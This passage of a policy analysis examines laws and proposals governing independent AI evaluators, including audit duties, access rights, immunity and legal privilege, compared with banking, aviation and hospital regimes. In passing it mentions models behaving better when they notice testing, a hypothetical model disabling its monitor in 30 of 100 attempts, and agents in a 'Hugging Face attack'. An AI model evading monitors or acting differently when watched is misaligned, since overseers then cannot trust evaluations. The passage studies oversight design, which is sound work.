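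An audit report under AB 1405 could also hurt the company. The report has to list the auditor's remedies for any deficiencies, and if the company doesn't adopt them, a plaintiff can ask why. The auditor has to keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so someone could subpoena them long after the company has replaced the model. The law therefore makes an audit more attractive mainly to a company that will fix what auditors find.

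Amendments on August 24 clarified that developers do not need an audit to operate in California. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the amendments and argued that companies can use impact assessments and risk management programs without the problems that third-party audits create. But companies using these methods judge themselves. California has rejected self-assessment for companion chatbots and now requires their operators to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

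The voluntary approach to advanced models may not last. Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts on placing IVOs inside AI companies and to report by November 16.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years to hire an independent auditor annually to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

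The bill would settle several issues that evaluators now have to negotiate:

- The IVO gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report has to describe any significant limits on its access.
- It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the government's copy first.
- The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days. Federal or state officials who think it has removed too much can ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.
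- If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model.

A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A large developer might be able to afford $365 million a year, but it would find the suspension of a model much harder to ignore.

The bill does little to reduce the developer's own legal risk. It exempts reports and supporting materials that the government receives from an IVO from freedom-of-information requests. But attorneys general, who are among the officials most likely to sue, could also get the reports. The bill's rules on audits and verification do not keep a report out of a private lawsuit or preserve privilege over documents an IVO reads. The right to "unredacted materials" could therefore lead to an early dispute over whether that right covers legal advice.

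The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23 and lists no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, Republican Jay Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers in January.

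According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version targets frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules. A company shouldn't postpone complying with California's law in the hope that Congress will override it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

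Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other," as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). It has no penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could keep its promise by hiring a consulting firm for a short, confidential review.

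The accord may still have some legal effect. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says the companies "are committed to doing this", so a company that then hired no outside evaluator could face a claim that it had misled the public. The board committee also matters, because directors who have received an evaluator's report can't easily claim they weren't told about the problem.

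### What METR lacks that bank examiners have

Anthropic's comparison of METR to resident bank examiners helps show how much a law could add. Since 2006, for example, federal law has let a bank give its regulator a privileged document without waiving the privilege against anyone else. The bank's lawyers can therefore let an examiner read a memo that they would never show an outside evaluator.

| | Federal bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
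|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Comes from a statute | Comes from Anthropic's agreement |
| Questioning staff | Can question officers under oath | Can talk to staff who are willing |
| Legal advice | Can read it without destroying the bank's privilege | Gets no privileged material |
| If the company obstructs them | Obstruction is a crime | METR can complain publicly or leave |
| If they find a danger | Their agency can order changes and impose fines | METR can recommend changes and publish |
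| Personal liability | An injured person generally can't sue a federal employee for carelessness at work | Depends on METR's contract and insurance |
| Publication | Reports are confidential | METR can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |

Like bank examiners, METR sees a company's daily work, but it has few of their powers. Its one clear advantage over them is that it can publish what it finds. Bank examiners' findings stay secret, partly because bad news can start a run on a bank, so the public has to trust the regulator to act. But when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors that most depositors had no way of knowing about, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that it hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

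Congress could extend the protection for privileged documents to METR without making it a regulator. But Congress would have to limit that protection to licensed evaluators. Otherwise, a company could show privileged documents to a friendly consultant, advertise the review, and still withhold the documents from everyone else.

### Other ways to protect people who share information

*Patient-safety reports.* Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to a listed patient safety organization. Those analyses are privileged, so an injured patient usually can't get them in a lawsuit. The patient can still get the medical record. If a nurse gives ten times the right dose, the patient can see the dose in the chart but not the nurse's explanation to the safety organization. Hospitals and patients have fought over which documents are privileged. In 2017, Florida's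 Supreme Court held that patients had a right under the state constitution to records of harmful incidents that a hospital had placed in its patient-safety system.

AI companies have no comparable body that can collect confidential analyses and look for patterns. One could have been useful in 2026, when testing environments set up by the same firm led to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's license, generally can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

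NASA's reporting system protects individuals from their regulator, but injured passengers can still sue airlines. Employees of AI companies have no similar body that invites reports of mistakes and has no power to punish them. NASA's system doesn't bind employers, so a similar body for AI wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from dismissing its three researchers, and protecting employees from retaliation would need a separate rule.

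*Cyber threat sharing.* The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address, if they follow its rules. It also gives them an antitrust exemption and lets them share such information with the federal government without waiving privilege. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it the next month with a short extension, so lawyers need to check whether it is in force.

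The act may cover a prompt that makes an AI agent break into a server. It probably doesn't cover evidence that a model behaves better when it notices it is being tested, although rival developers could learn just as much from that evidence. Companies that want to compare findings about a model's behavior lack clear protection of this kind.

*Vetted researchers.* The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data about certain risks to society applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or a trade secret. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

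Having a neutral body decide who gets access prevents a platform from shutting out its critics and protects it from having to hand over data to anyone who asks. Disputes can still go to court. AI evaluation outside the AI Office's own work mostly lacks such a body. The duty to propose an alternative would also help, because a company couldn't refuse access just by citing trade secrets. Platforms can still resist, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

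### Should evaluators have immunity?

If a model causes deaths after an evaluator judged it safe, the victims' families may sue the evaluator as well as the developer. A nonprofit evaluator could go bankrupt just defending itself. The FRONTIER Act would therefore protect licensed independent verification organizations from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

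Protecting licensed assessors from lawsuits would probably persuade more organizations to apply for a license, and some assessors might write more frankly if a mistaken forecast couldn't ruin them. But assessors who don't fear a lawsuit may also work less carefully. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, points out that the government could revoke the license of an assessor whose work fails in practice. Revocation would punish the assessor after the harm has occurred but wouldn't compensate the victims.

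The exception is also too narrow because it covers only physical harm. A business that lost $1 billion couldn't sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied on purpose. A better law would require IVOs to carry insurance, limit their liability for honest mistakes to the insured amount, and give no protection for deliberate lies.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity wouldn't excuse an IVO from answering a subpoena for its files, or protect it if a developer sued over a leaked secret. The FTC is expected to examine the evaluator METR as part of its inquiry into AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. CBS News reports that the agency also plans to subpoena third-party organizations.

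### Should the company's report stay out of court?

Companies would gain more from a rule that keeps an evaluator's findings out of lawsuits. Supporters argue that people write more honestly when they don't expect a hostile lawyer to read the result, and that companies will then find and fix more problems. Opponents say an injured person may have no other way to prove what the company knew.

In the invented example from the discussion of whether it is safer not to know, not testing cost the company $3 million on average, and documented knowledge of a flaw raised its chance of liability from 30% to 60%. Suppose that the chance stays at 30% if the findings are kept out of court.

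| Rule | Company tests and makes the better fix | Company tests and fixes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $1.32 million | $5.10 million |
| Findings always stay out of court | $1.11 million | $3.00 million |
| Findings stay out only if the company fixes the flaw | $1.11 million | $5.10 million |

With full protection, testing never increases the company's expected liability, even if the company ignores the results, so it would have one less reason to refuse evaluators. But the rule saves the careful company $210,000 and the careless one $2.1 million. It also halves the legal savings from fixing the flaw, from $3.78 million to $1.89 million. The third rule helps only the careful company, although a company that isn't sure it can fix a flaw may still prefer not to look for it.

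The evidence that legal protection makes people more candid is mixed. Aviation workers have sent NASA more than two million reports, but most of them had their own licenses to protect, whereas a company fears lawsuits. By 2019, 14 years after Congress protected patient-safety reports, about 59% of general hospitals were working with a safety organization. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access without any such protection. Protection would probably help most with the material they still withhold, such as internal inquiries led by lawyers.

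Lawmakers don't have to choose between full secrecy and none. Several existing laws protect a report while leaving the underlying facts available:

| Design | What stays out of court | What an injured person can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash investigations | The National Transportation Safety Board's report with its conclusions about the cause, although anyone can read it | Investigators' factual reports, witnesses and other evidence |
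| Cyber incident reports under a 2022 federal law | The report to the government and documents created only to prepare it | Logs, emails and anything else the company had for another reason |
| Bank examinations | Privileged documents that the bank gave its regulator | Facts and ordinary business records |

The crash rule suits AI evaluation best because the public can still read the whole report. It lets investigators say what they think went wrong without deciding who should pay. If a similar rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood's conclusions about the agents' reasoning could not have been shown to a jury. California could still have demanded the transcripts, questioned OpenAI's engineers and used the company's admissions.

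AI evaluations raise a problem that crash investigations seldom do, because evaluators often create new facts. If a model disables its monitor in 30 of 100 attempts during an experiment, that result may exist only in the evaluator's report. A good law would treat the result as a fact, along with the test conditions and the date the company received the result. It would protect early drafts, frank discussions of possible repairs, and the evaluator's opinion about why the model disabled the monitor.

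A company could abuse such a rule by putting every embarrassing document into the evaluator's file and then claiming that the file was protected. The 2022 cyber law limits this by protecting only documents that a company created solely for its report. An AI law could use the same test and withdraw the protection from a company that hid records from the evaluator.

A law that keeps the evaluator's opinion out of court should also require the company to keep the model in a form that outsiders can test, so that an injured person's own expert can run the tests again. OpenAI didn't keep the main model in the Hugging Face attack in that form.
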